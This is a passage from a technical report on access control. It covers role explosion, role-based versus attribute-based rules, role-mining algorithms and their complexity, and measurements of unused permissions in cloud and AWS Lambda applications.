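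At the other end of the trade-off, where everyone shares one role, changing jobs creates no new surplus because everyone already holds every permission. Permissions can still fall out of use, though. If the firm closes the system that permission h controls, all three people keep h until somebody removes it from the role. O'Connor and Loomis warn that this kind of drift within roles can leave users with dangerous combinations of permissions "now with the efficiency of roles". If a role has 1,000 members, failing to remove one unused permission leaves 1,000 excess permissions, one for each member.

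The two problems can also make each other worse. A long list of roles is harder to review, so obsolete roles stay on it and make it longer. Almost a quarter of the roles at the financial company were empty, so some of the apparent role explosion there came from roles that nobody had deleted.

### When people hold several roles

If people may hold more than one role at a time, the firm in the three-job example can create a base role {a, b} for everyone and add-on roles {c, d}, {e, f} and {g, h} for the three jobs. Each person holds the base role and one add-on, so the total excess is 0. This takes four roles instead of three, but a change to the shared permissions requires editing one role rather than three.

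The larger reduction in roles comes when people combine jobs. If people do three jobs in every possible combination and each person can hold only one role, the organization needs seven precise roles. The base role and three add-ons still cover every case. With ten jobs, it would need 1,023 precise roles under the one-role limit, or 11 roles with add-ons. Commercial software supports similar arrangements. SAP's business software, for example, has single roles and composite roles built from them (Anderer, 2023).

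Open Measure quotes an example in which the saving is more doubtful. A university has 10,000 students and 100 courses, and each student should see only the courses they are enrolled in. If each student can hold only one role, the university could need a role for every student, because two students rarely choose exactly the same courses. If students can hold several roles, 100 roles are enough, one for each course, and no student has excess permissions. But each role then contains a single permission, so the university is assigning permissions one by one, which is the work that roles were supposed to save.

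Smaller roles therefore move much of the complexity from the list of roles to the list of who holds them. They also make it easy for one person to accumulate too many roles, which Franqueira and Wieringa consider a particular danger to least privilege. At Dresdner Bank, users could not switch a role off, so anyone who logged in had the permissions of every role they held.

Another approach is a hierarchy, in which senior roles inherit all the permissions of junior roles. This avoids listing the same permissions twice, but it may give senior roles too many permissions. In an example from Franqueira and Wieringa, a project manager inherits a programmer's permissions, including the right to change software customers are using, even though the manager may lack the skill to do so safely.

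A combination of roles also can't limit someone to files that meet two conditions at once, because roles add permissions together. Suppose that in the firm with 12 departments and 8 regions, each department keeps a separate set of files in each region, making 96 sets. An accountant in the north needs only the northern accounting set. To avoid creating 96 roles, the firm might create one for each department and one for each region. The accounting role would then cover 8 sets and the northern role 12. Since the two roles have one set in common, the accountant would have access to 19 sets, 18 more than needed.

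### Rules based on attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can express this directly. Its rules test attributes, which are facts about the user, the resource or the circumstances. One rule could let people open a file if their department and region match the file's and their clearance is high enough. That rule replaces all 288 roles if the files and staff records have the right labels. Another rule could let doctors open the records of their own patients, and a third could let students see the courses they have enrolled in. Rules can also depend on the time of day. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) gives the example of a bank that allows tellers access only between 7:30 am and 5 pm.

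Rules can reduce some kinds of creep. When the accountant moves to the south and the personnel department updates the record, access to the northern files ends immediately, without anyone having to remember to withdraw it. But if the record is out of date, the access is too. A rule written for a project also remains after the project ends unless somebody deletes it.

Rules can multiply too. One rule can replace hundreds of roles only when permissions follow a regular pattern. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that ABAC may require up to 2ⁿ rules, as many as with roles, if every combination of n conditions needs different treatment. *Divide and Control* (2016), a TDWI trade article, also says that rules tend to proliferate as needs change, but argues that each change can take much less work than with roles.

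The main objection to ABAC is that it makes it harder to list who can do what. With roles, a reviewer can look up a person's roles and read the permissions in each. Kuhn and colleagues explain that with ABAC, the reviewer may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the system uses, and it can be impossible to determine the risk of a particular job. Elliott rejects pure ABAC for this reason, asking how an organisation could report who had access to what after a breach. NIST describes the approach as potentially "easy to set up but complex to manage".

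Kuhn and colleagues reply that organisations can combine the two methods. Roles set the maximum that a person may ever do, and rules can only reduce it. A person gets only the permissions that are in their active roles and that the rules currently allow. A reviewer can therefore find the maximum by reading the roles alone.

This design also reduces the number of roles and rules needed if roles cover the conditions that seldom change, such as a person's position or office, and rules cover those that change often. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no conditions, four stable and six changeable. Using only roles or only rules could require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The combined design requires at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules, or 80 in all. This assumes that the same rules suit every role. If working at night should restrict tellers in one way and auditors in another, the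 firm needs separate rules for each, and in the worst case it needs 16 × 64 = 1,024 rules.

The reply answers only part of the objection, because the maximum may be far larger than what a person can actually do. If a hospital uses one doctor role and a rule that limits doctors to their own patients, the role has to include every patient's record. A reviewer who reads only the roles would conclude that any doctor might open any record. To find out which doctors can open a particular record, the reviewer still has to apply the rule to the hospital's current list of doctors and patients.

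## Role mining: computing roles from existing permissions

An organisation can reduce the expense of designing roles by hand by using role mining, which computes roles from a record of who already holds which permissions. Li, Li and colleagues argue in *Role Mining for Engineering and Optimizing Role Based Access Control Systems* that existing permissions reflect what an organisation's work and security require, so its roles should appear as patterns in those permissions.

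### The role mining problem

The input to role mining is a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission. A cell contains 1 if the user holds the permission and 0 otherwise. Vaidya, Atluri and Guo formally defined the role mining problem in 2007. *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems* (Ene, Horne and colleagues, 2008) restates it as finding the smallest set of roles that can give every user exactly the permissions in the table.

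Suppose a small clinic has five staff and five permissions.

| | Read records | Edit records | View invoices | Send invoices | Run reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so the clinic would need five roles if each person could hold only one. If people can hold several, three roles are enough. The Records role contains the two permissions for records, Billing contains the two for invoices, and Reporting contains the right to run reports. Ana holds Records, Ben holds Records and Billing, Cara holds Billing, Dev holds Billing and Reporting, and Eli holds Records and Reporting.

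Two roles can't reproduce the table, because Ana's right to read records, Cara's right to view invoices and Dev's right to run reports must each come from a different role. A role that covered any two of these would give both people both permissions, but Ana can't view invoices or run reports, and Cara can't run reports.

In mathematical terms, role mining factors one table into two. Let X be the table of users and permissions, Y a table of users and roles, and Z a table of roles and permissions. With k roles, the tables must satisfy

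xᵢⱼ = (yᵢ₁ ∧ z₁ⱼ) ∨ (yᵢ₂ ∧ z₂ⱼ) ∨ … ∨ (yᵢₖ ∧ zₖⱼ),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". User i has permission j if at least one of the k roles both belongs to user i and contains permission j. This works like ordinary matrix multiplication, except that 1 ∨ 1 = 1, because holding a permission through two roles is the same as holding it through one.

### Allowing some mismatches

An exact answer may need too many roles to be useful, so researchers also study versions of the problem that tolerate errors. Molloy, Li and colleagues (2009) describe two in *Evaluating Role Mining Algorithms*. In the δ-approximate version, the goal is to find the fewest roles that leave at most δ cells different from the original table. In the minimal-noise version, the number of roles is fixed and the goal is to have the fewest mismatched cells. At the clinic, allowing one mismatch doesn't reduce the number of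 roles needed, because any set of two roles leaves at least two mismatches.

Both versions count every mismatch equally, although the consequences differ. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (Crampton, Eiben and colleagues, 2024) points out that an extra permission is a potential security problem, while a missing one may prevent somebody from working. The next table shows the fewest mismatches the clinic can have, depending on which kinds it accepts.

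| Number of roles | Either kind allowed | Only missing permissions allowed | Only extra permissions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 11 |

With two roles, the clinic gets the fewest mismatches by keeping Records and Billing and dropping Reporting. The only two mismatches are that Dev and Eli can no longer run reports. If the clinic insists that nobody loses access, it has to add the reporting permission to both roles, which gives Ana, Ben and Cara a permission they don't need.

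Molloy and colleagues object to counting the two errors equally, because they think it safer to give people too few permissions than too many. The access managers who spoke to Kern and colleagues tended to prefer too many, since missing access interrupts work. Crampton and colleagues let the organisation decide separately for each cell whether the algorithm may change it. The clinic could forbid any new access to patient records, for example, but let the algorithm give the reporting permission to more people. Their method can also list the best available combinations of role count and mismatches for an administrator to choose from.

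### Why the problem is hard in general

In role mining, deciding whether k roles are enough to reproduce the existing permissions is NP-complete. This means that a fast algorithm for every case would also provide a fast way to solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows one.

Vaidya, Atluri and Guo proved this using the set basis problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a collection of sets and a number k, whether k building-block sets are enough to form every set in the collection by taking unions. For example, the blocks {a, b}, {c, d} and {e} can form {a, b}, {a, b, c, d}, {c, d}, {c, d, e} and {a, b, e}.

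Any such problem converts directly into role mining. Each set in the collection becomes a user, each element becomes a permission, and the building blocks become roles. The five sets above become the clinic's five rows. A solution with k blocks exists exactly when a solution with k roles exists, so a fast algorithm for role mining would also solve the set basis problem quickly. To show that role mining is hard, the conversion must go from set basis to role mining, because easy problems can also be converted into hard ones.

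The proof also requires that a proposed answer be easy to check. To check one, a computer only has to combine the permissions in each user's roles and compare the result with the table.

Ene and colleagues cite results showing that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonably close approximation to the minimum number of roles in every case. However, Crampton and colleagues prove that if both the number of roles and the number of allowed mismatches are small, the time required grows only moderately with the size of the table. The problem stays hard if only one of them is small, even with zero mismatches or a single role.

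### Why many real tables are easier

These results concern the worst possible tables. Ene and colleagues could solve nine practical cases exactly because most of the cells in those tables were redundant.

Two filled cells are compatible if one role could cover both, which requires both users to hold both permissions. At the clinic, Ana's right to read records is compatible only with the other record permissions held by Ana, Ben and Eli. Ben's right to read records is compatible with all of those cells and with his invoice permissions. Any role that covers Ana's cell can therefore be extended to cover Ben's. The algorithm sets Ben's cell aside, solves the smaller problem, and then adds the cell to whichever role covers Ana's.

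Repeating this step reduces the clinic's 14 filled cells to three, no two of which are compatible. Each of the three becomes the starting point of a role, and the algorithm puts the other eleven back. It never has to search through combinations of roles.

Large organisations have the same kind of redundancy when many people hold overlapping permissions. The reductions completely solved the problem in seven of the nine datasets. In the other two, they left 97 and 44 cells, few enough for an exhaustive method to solve the rest.

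| Dataset | Users | Permissions | Filled cells | Fewest roles | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas large | 3,485 | 10,127 | 185,294 | 398 | 1,729 |
| Americas small | 3,477 | 1,587 | 105,205 | 178 | 448 |
| APJ | 2,044 | 1,164 | 6,841 | 453 | 43 |
| EMEA | 35 | 3,046 | 7,220 | 34 | 0.68 |
| Healthcare | 46 | 46 | 1,486 | 14 | 0.02 |
| Domino | 79 | 231 | 730 | 20 | 0.03 |
| Customer | 10,021 | 277 | 45,427 | 276 | 72 |
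| Firewall 1 | 365 | 709 | 31,951 | 64 | 3 |
| Firewall 2 | 325 | 590 | 36,428 | 10 | 2 |

The first four datasets came from systems that gave Hewlett-Packard's business partners access to its network. The healthcare data came from the US Veterans' Administration, the Domino data from a server, and the customer data from one of Hewlett-Packard's clients. The firewall tables record which network addresses can reach which others, so their "users" are addresses rather than people. Ene and colleagues also built a faster approximate method, which needed 2% more roles than the minimum on average and 12% more at worst.

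The minimum set of roles may not be useful. The EMEA dataset needs 34 roles for 35 users, and the customer dataset needs 276 roles for 277 permissions. Ene and colleagues concede that in cases like these, roles only add a layer of complexity. In the largest dataset, about four-fifths of the roles contained a single user and all of that user's permissions. Ene and colleagues also reported that the biggest barrier to role mining in practice was that customers would not deploy roles they couldn't understand.

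### Larger tables

The 2008 reductions often leave much of a newer benchmark table intact and can take days on large ones, according to *Breaking the Trade-Off* (Kindynis, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (Tripunitara, 2024) narrows the search to roles that can't be enlarged. The search can still find an optimal solution, because any smaller role in one can be enlarged to its full size without giving anyone a new permission. But the number of roles that can't be enlarged can be enormous, and Kindynis reports that Tripunitara's approximate method ran for four to six days on the largest benchmarks.

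Kindynis combined exact and approximate methods in four stages. If a table has too many candidate roles to hold in memory, the program examines up to 1.5 million of them, adopts the largest, removes the cells that role covers, and repeats. Once the candidates fit in memory, it applies reductions like those of Ene and colleagues. If too many candidates remain for an exact search, it adopts the largest ones until the search is feasible. Finally, an optimisation program finds the smallest set of roles that covers the remaining cells.

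If n cells remain, the greedy third stage is guaranteed to use at most (ln n + 1) times the minimum number of roles. With 100,000 cells that factor is about 12.5, but the greedy method usually came within 5 to 15% of the minimum on a standard set of benchmarks. The guarantee doesn't contradict the earlier result about approximation, because the program must first list all the candidate roles, and their number can grow exponentially.

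Kindynis tested the program on 31 tables from a company with about 80,000 users and found the exact minimum number of roles for 26 of them. In those 26, the reductions left less than 1% of the filled cells. The largest table had 1.35 million filled cells and took an hour and a half on an ordinary laptop, although its result may not be the minimum. Computing time therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle for many organisations. Across the company's systems, the program needed about 30% to 90% fewer roles than the company was using, and 53% fewer on average. However, as Ene and colleagues had also found, many of the resulting roles had only one user.

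### Measuring more than the number of roles

A small set of roles can still be laborious to manage if each one contains hundreds of permissions or people need many roles each. Li and colleagues therefore proposed a broader measure called weighted structural complexity. For a system of roles it is

w₁|R| + w₂|UA| + w₃|PA| + w₄|RH| + w₅|DUPA|.

Here |R| is the number of roles, |UA| the number of times a user is assigned a role, and |PA| the number of times a role is assigned a permission. |RH| counts the links through which one role inherits from another, leaving out links that others already imply. |DUPA| counts permissions given directly to users, outside any role. Each weight sets how much one item of its kind adds to the total, and an infinite weight forbids items of that kind.

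The clinic has at least three options. It can do without roles, use the three roles described above, or use Records and Billing and grant the reporting permission directly to Dev and Eli. The table sets every weight to 1, except in the second-to-last column, which gives roles a weight of 0.

| Design | Roles | Role memberships | Permissions in roles | Direct grants | Total if roles are free | Total if each role costs 1 |
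|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Three roles | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Two roles and direct grants | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

If roles have zero weight, the mixed design is the simplest of the three. If each role has a weight of 1, the mixed design is no simpler than having no roles, because the clinic is too small for the savings to exceed the added weight. Some weights lead to absurd results. For example, if roles and memberships have zero weight and direct grants are forbidden, the best solution is to create a separate role for every permission.

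Molloy and colleagues used this measure to compare nine algorithms. They published results for eight, leaving out one that closely resembled another and did slightly worse. The averages below are from their main comparison, which used eight datasets, seven from Ene and colleagues' collection and one generated from a template for a university.

| Algorithm | Average number of roles | Average complexity with all weights at 1 |
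|---|---|---|
| HP role minimisation | 102 | 4,358 |
| Graph Optimization | 108 | 2,924 |
| HP edge minimisation | 140 | 2,610 |
| HierarchicalMiner | 160 | 2,335 |
| DynamicMiner | 231 | 4,639 |
| PairCount | 397 | 3,963 |
| CompleteMiner | 566 | 5,778 |
| ORCA | 928 | 13,778 |

Ene and colleagues' role minimiser produced the fewest roles, but its systems were nearly twice as complex as HierarchicalMiner's. ORCA did worst on both measures, probably because it limits each permission and each user to one role. Molloy and colleagues concluded that minimising the number of roles is the wrong goal. Their research group also developed HierarchicalMiner and the complexity measure on which it did best, but fewer roles can mean more work with any algorithm.

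They also tested whether the algorithms could rediscover roles built into artificial data. In data with two layers of roles, business and functional, the first 40 or so roles from HierarchicalMiner nearly matched the originals. In data shaped like a tree of departments and offices, HierarchicalMiner was among the worst, and no algorithm closely matched the original roles. A compact set of roles may therefore bear little resemblance to how the organisation works.

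### Mining preserves past creep

All these methods aim to reproduce, exactly or nearly, the permissions that people already hold. Frank, Buhmann and Basin warn in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) that the closer the fit, the more likely existing mistakes are to carry over into the new roles. The table records G, the permissions granted, but not which of them any task needs. An exact solution leaves every user's G unchanged, so it preserves all the excess permissions that users have accumulated.

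Suppose Ben used to work with patient records, moved to billing, and kept the old permissions. Ben's row has four 1s where it should have two. Role mining fits this row by assigning Ben both the Records and Billing roles. A reviewer who might have noticed two odd permissions on a billing clerk's account now sees two official roles, which look deliberate.

Permission creep is worse when many people share it. If the clinic set up all its billing accounts by copying an old one that had a leftover permission to delete invoices, every billing clerk would have that permission. A role-mining algorithm would put it in the Billing role because all the clerks have it, and everyone who later joined the billing team would receive it too.

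The program in the Delft thesis simplifies the set of roles without tightening access. It reproduces the existing permissions exactly, so a stolen account can reach just as much as before. Kindynis nevertheless claims that the reduction in roles means 50% fewer routes by which an attacker could gain privileges. The thesis describes least privilege as ensuring that the new roles don't give users permissions they previously lacked, which leaves their existing excess permissions in place.

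Mining can still help a reviewer find mistakes. Ene and colleagues suggest that roles with a single user may point to exceptional or erroneous permissions. This only helps if somebody investigates those roles, and their largest dataset had about 300 of them.

### Treating odd permissions as noise

One response is to let the algorithm ignore permissions that don't fit. Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues observe in *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* that real data are never completely clean. Frank and colleagues go further. They look for the roles that most probably produced the table, given that some cells are exceptions, rather than for the table's most compact description.

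In their main model, users' roles determine most cells, but each cell has some chance of being set at random instead. The algorithm estimates the roles and the rate of exceptions together. If 40 clerks share the same ten permissions and one of them also has an eleventh, the model can treat the eleventh as an exception instead of adding a role for it.

Frank and colleagues first tested this on artificial tables, where they knew the correct answer. They randomised between 5% and 75% of the cells and used the algorithms to reconstruct the original. Even at the worst noise levels, at most about 8% of permissions were wrongly missing and 7.5% wrongly present. The model also gave each cell a confidence score, and cells with higher scores were less likely to be wrong.

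The correct roles for real tables are unknown, so the researchers tested how well the learned roles predicted permissions. They learned roles from 80% of the users, then gave each remaining user the roles of the most similar user in the first group and counted the wrong cells. The table below compares their recommended model with a greedy method that compresses the data. The second column shows the share of cells that are filled, which is roughly the error of an algorithm that predicts nobody has any permissions.

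| Dataset | Share of cells filled | Error of the probabilistic model | Error of the compression method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall 1 | 12.3% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Firewall 2 | 19.0% | 3.4% | 19.5% |
| Domino | 4.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Americas small | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Customer | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| EMEA | 6.8% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

On the two firewall tables, the probabilistic model did far better than the compression method, which was no better than predicting no permissions at all. On the customer and EMEA tables, both methods did worse than that baseline. Ene and colleagues could hardly compress those same two tables, which may therefore contain few real roles.

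Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the roles were free of creep. The test gives an algorithm credit for predicting the permissions people hold, whether or not they need them. If every billing clerk can delete invoices because of a copied account, the algorithm scores points for predicting that the next clerk can too. Noise removal works best on isolated leftover permissions, but copied accounts and shared templates produce leftover permissions in a regular pattern.

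Role mining can also remove the wrong permissions. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception without more information. If only one technician can restore the backups, that permission will look like noise. They suggest giving a human expert a list of exceptions ranked by likelihood, which is much shorter than a list of every permission.

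Li and colleagues offer a more cautious arrangement that keeps exceptions as direct grants to individual users. Nobody loses access, and new users don't inherit the exceptions through a role. But the exceptions remain until a reviewer removes them.

### Adding business information and constraints

Job titles, departments and locations can supply some of the missing information. Frank and colleagues added a term for such business attributes to their model and reported that the resulting roles were easier to interpret. That addresses the complaint of Ene and colleagues' customers, who wouldn't deploy roles they couldn't understand.

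Such information can also help with creep. If the clinic's records show that Ben is a billing clerk, and no other billing clerk can edit patient records, Ben's old permission to edit them stands out. But job titles only show which people should have similar access, not what that access should be. If all the billing clerks have the same leftover permission, their shared title makes it look more legitimate.

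Another approach is to restrict the roles an algorithm may produce. *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) limits the number of permissions in each role and proves that the problem remains NP-complete. Kindynis suggests favouring roles with, say, at least five users and five permissions. Limits on size can make roles easier to review, but if the solution must still reproduce the table, they don't reduce anyone's access, because a user whose permissions no longer fit in one role receives two.

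Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as approving suppliers and paying invoices, can expose one harmful kind of creep. If somebody in the table can do both, no set of roles can both reproduce the table exactly and satisfy the rule, so the organisation has to decide which permission to withdraw. The rules only catch combinations that somebody thought to prohibit.

### Mining from use

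The most direct reply to the objection is to fill the table with the permissions people use rather than the ones they hold. If Ben hasn't opened a patient record since moving to billing, the logs contain no such requests, so a table built from them will have zeros in Ben's first two columns and the algorithm will give Ben only the Billing role. This also removes leftover permissions that every clerk shares, as long as nobody uses them.

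Much recent work mines attribute rules from logs as an alternative to roles. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) aims for rules that people can read, which matters because reviewers have to approve them. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) reviews methods that extract rules from large, noisy logs and methods that train a classifier on past decisions to use in place of a written policy. It endorses an earlier conclusion that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy, so people must revise the output.

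Logs introduce other errors. Suppose Dev and Eli run reports only at the end of each quarter. A table built from logs for April and May has an empty reporting column, so the algorithm creates no Reporting role, and neither of them can run reports at the end of June. A longer log reduces this risk, but it also retains permissions that people used at the start of the period and no longer need. The same problem arises when an administrator uses logs to decide which permissions to remove from a single account. Logs can also contain misuse. If Ben still looks up patients' records out of curiosity, the algorithm counts those lookups as evidence that he needs access.

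Mining from use can thus remove much of the excess from accumulation, but its effect on pooling depends on what each row represents. If the logs identify only the account behind each request, the software firm's agent from the earlier example gets a single row for all three tasks. The mined permissions would then be close to U, and the excess from pooling would remain. For each task to have its own row, each log entry would have to record which task it belonged to.

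## How much unused permission cloud systems carry

Published figures suggest that cloud accounts use only one or two per cent of the permissions they hold. Most of these figures come from companies that sell tools for removing unused permissions. An academic study of 789 cloud applications also found a very large gap between permissions held and used, but fewer than a quarter of the applications accounted for nearly all of it. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and how they averaged it.

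### How the usual measure works

The usual measure is the number of permissions an account used during some period, often 90 days, divided by the number it holds. An account that used 20 of its 1,000 permissions has a ratio of 2%. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) calls the difference between permissions granted and permissions used the "permissions gap", and counts an account as inactive if it has used none of its permissions in the last 90 days.

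If H is the set of permissions used in the period, the ratio is |H|/|G|. H is an estimate of U, the permissions that current tasks need, but like roles mined from logs, it can miss permissions that people rarely need.

There is a little evidence on how often people need unused permissions again. Sonrai Security sells software that blocks sensitive permissions nobody has used recently and lets people ask for them back. It reports that an average enterprise made six such requests in 90 days. That is very few for an organisation with thousands of accounts, but the figure covers only sensitive permissions, and most yearly tasks would fall outside the 90 days.

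The ratio also treats all permissions alike. An account with a thousand unused rights to view settings looks much worse than one with a single unused right to delete every backup. Microsoft classed more than half of all cloud permissions as high-risk, meaning their misuse could leak data or disrupt a service. It therefore also calculates a "Permission Creep Index", which reflects unused high-risk permissions and the number of resources an account can reach.

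Another difficulty is that the number of permissions granted depends on how many operations the cloud providers offer. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found 51,000 permissions in 2023, up from 40,000 in 2022. An administrator who held all of them and used 400 would have gone from using 1% to using 0.8% while doing exactly the same work. Even the number of operations in a single service is uncertain. Yeboah-Duako and Datta give 106 for S3, Amazon's file storage service, in one part of their paper and 229 in another.

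Finally, the ratio does not measure excess from pooling, because a permission counts as used if any task used it. The software firm's agent from the earlier example would score 100% after a perfect clean-up, even though it would still have excess from pooling.

### An analysis of 789 applications

Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimated which permissions programs need from their code instead of from logs. They studied applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions whenever an event, such as a web request, triggers them. An application can have one function or dozens. The developer sets each function's permissions in a policy.

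In October 2025 the researchers collected GitHub projects with at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. They found 2,553 AWS applications that used the Serverless Framework, a popular deployment tool. They analysed the 789 applications written in JavaScript, TypeScript, Python or Go that defined a policy for at least one function and that their software could process. These contained 1,293 functions. All the code is public, and some of it may never have handled real data. One application they describe in detail is a starter project for developers to build on.

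Their program, PrivLess, traces each function's code, including any shared modules it calls, and lists every request to an AWS service. It then uses a table the researchers compiled from AWS's documentation and software kits to look up the permission each request needs. For example, reading a stored file requires `s3:GetObject`, but reading a particular version of it requires `s3:GetObjectVersion`.

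PrivLess next compares these permissions with the developer's policy, after replacing each wildcard with all the operations it covers. If the code appears to need a permission that the developer didn't grant, PrivLess drops it, on the assumption that the application already works without it. PrivLess also adds back some granted permissions that the code doesn't visibly use, in case the analysis missed something. A permission qualifies only if it belongs to a service the function uses and no other function in the application visibly uses that permission. A function that only reads data can't regain write permissions.

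Code has an advantage over logs because it contains a program's yearly tasks as well as its daily ones. But PrivLess can miss requests that the code makes indirectly. In one application, a framework passed AWS connections between parts of the program in a way PrivLess couldn't follow. If PrivLess misses a request and doesn't add the permission back, it counts a needed permission as excess.

### Why the average and the share differ

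By any of the paper's figures, developers granted more than 250 times as many permissions as PrivLess found necessary. In total, they granted 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, which comes to about 682 and 2.4 per application, or 416 and 1.5 per function. The results section gives similar averages per application, 683.37 and 2.40. The introduction gives 418.75 and 1.55, which it also describes as averages per application, although they are close to the averages per function.

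Yet only 376 applications, or 47.7%, had any excess permissions. The average is high because a few applications held a very large number of them. Suppose nine applications each hold exactly the two permissions they need, and a tenth has a wildcard that gives it 5,000. The ten applications then average about 502 permissions each, although only one has any excess.

The real data have much the same shape. The 184 applications with wildcards in their permissions averaged 2,877.62 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged 14.72, so 23% of the applications held 98% of the permissions. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, which describes an ordinary case much better than the average does.

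The figure of 47.7% may be too low. Yeboah-Duako and Datta classed 59.2% of the applications with wildcards as over-privileged. They treated the other 75 or so as having no excess permissions, though most of the wildcards in the study covered every operation of a service, and few programs need all of those.

*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) examined about 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated procedures for tasks such as testing and publishing software, and found that 99.8% were over-privileged. A workflow counts as over-privileged whether it has one unnecessary permission or a hundred, so the two studies' percentages can be high even when the typical excess is small.

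Some of the unused permissions in the Lambda applications were dangerous. Yeboah-Duako and Datta classified permissions by looking for keywords in their names. By this method, 93 applications had permissions that could help an attacker gain further privileges, but only 19 needed them. Twelve applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, for example by disabling activity logs, and none needed them. The paper reports the 93 applications as 18.8% of the total, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%.

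### How much sharing contributes

In 699 of the applications, the developer had written one policy for all the functions, while only 52 relied entirely on a separate policy for each function. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that applications with a single policy had 95.94 times the permissions they needed, compared with 3.60 times for those with separate policies. Several other things contribute to this difference, so it doesn't show by itself that sharing permissions causes most of the excess.

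At least 195 of the applications with a single policy had only one function, so their policies weren't shared. The 789 applications had 1,293 functions in total and at least one each, which means at least 285 applications had exactly one. At most 90 of those could have been outside the single-policy group, which leaves at least 195 in it.

The counting method also exaggerates the excess in applications with many functions. In the detailed cases, Yeboah-Duako and Datta count a granted permission once for every function that holds it, but count a needed permission only once for the whole application. One photo-management application has 18 functions that share 29 permissions, which makes 522 grants. PrivLess found 22 of the 29 necessary, so the paper reports a 95.8% reduction, from 522 to 22. But PrivLess's recommended policy still gives all 22 permissions to each of the 18 functions, which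 makes 396 grants, a reduction of 24% when both totals are counted per function.

Most of the overall average of 682 permissions comes from the 184 applications with wildcards. If they had held as many permissions as the others did on average, the overall average would have been about 15. The 52 applications with separate policies averaged 23.23 permissions, so none of them can have had a wildcard covering everything on AWS, since a single application with 5,000 permissions would have raised that average by 96. The comparison between single and separate policies is therefore partly a comparison between applications with very broad wildcards and applications without them.

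The 19 applications that combined a shared policy with separate ones averaged 1,089.47 permissions, more than those with only a shared policy. With so few applications, one or two wildcards could explain the higher average, but it illustrates that narrow policies achieve little if a broad one also applies.

A less dramatic comparison in the same paper may be a better guide. PrivLess could remove 73.97% of permissions from applications with a single policy, and still 41.35% from those with a separate policy for each function. Developers who write separate policies may also be more careful in general, so even this difference could overstate the benefit of splitting a policy.

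### Pooling and accumulation in five applications

The detailed cases allow a more direct test because they list many of the permissions that no function uses. Under this report's definitions, those permissions are excess from accumulation, even if the developer granted them on the first day and they never had a purpose.

The simplest case is a task-management application whose five functions create, list, retrieve, update and delete records in one database table. Each function needs only one permission, and no two need the same one. The developer gave all five the same six permissions, including a query permission that none of them uses.

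In the earlier notation, N(t) contains one permission for any given function, while U contains five and G contains six. Each function has four excess permissions from pooling and one from accumulation. The five functions have 30 grants in total, of which 5 are needed, 20 are excess from pooling and 5 are excess from accumulation. Deleting the query permission from the shared policy would remove only a fifth of the excess. To remove the rest, the developer would have to give each function its own policy. Until then, an attacker who took control of the function that lists tasks could also use it to delete them.

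This application would score very well on the usual measure. If all five functions ran during the 90 days, their shared account would be logged as using five of its six permissions (83%), even though each function needs only one of the six (17%).

The next table shows how many grants in each of the five detailed cases were certainly excess from accumulation. The remaining grants include needed permissions and excess from pooling, and may include more excess from accumulation.

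| Application | Functions | Service-wide wildcards | Total grants | Grants that no function needs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sharing | 10 | Yes | 3,110 | 3,030 | 97% |
| Restaurant orders | 11 | Yes | 570 | at least 539 | 95% |
| Social network | 20 | No | 82 | at least 40 | 49% |
| Photo management | 18 | No | 522 | at least 126 | 24% |
| Task management | 5 | No | 30 | 5 | 17% |

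In the two applications with service-wide wildcards, almost all the grants were for permissions that no function needed. The code-sharing application gave every function all 229 S3 operations so that one function could upload images. It also gave every function all 76 operations of an image-recognition service, although the application used only one, to read text in pictures. If this policy were split by function but kept its wildcards, the upload function would still have 303 permissions that nothing in the application needs.

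The restaurant application had a wildcard for CodeDeploy, an AWS service that installs new versions of software. The developer apparently meant it for the system that deploys the application, but put it in the policy for the running functions, none of which calls CodeDeploy. The wildcard covered 47 operations and applied to 11 functions, so this one line produced 517 of the 570 grants.

The social network's figure is less certain. All 40 grants in that row are for two permissions to send records to X-Ray, an AWS service that traces how requests pass through an application. PrivLess found no code that called X-Ray. If the platform sends those records for the functions, the functions need the permissions anyway, and the 40 grants aren't excess. The same two permissions account for 22 of the 539 grants in the restaurant application.

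Five applications are too few to establish a general proportion, but they suggest where the very large numbers come from. Wildcards produce huge amounts of accumulated excess, which is counted once for each function. Where developers listed permissions one by one, far fewer grants were for permissions that no function needed, and pooling could account for more of the excess.

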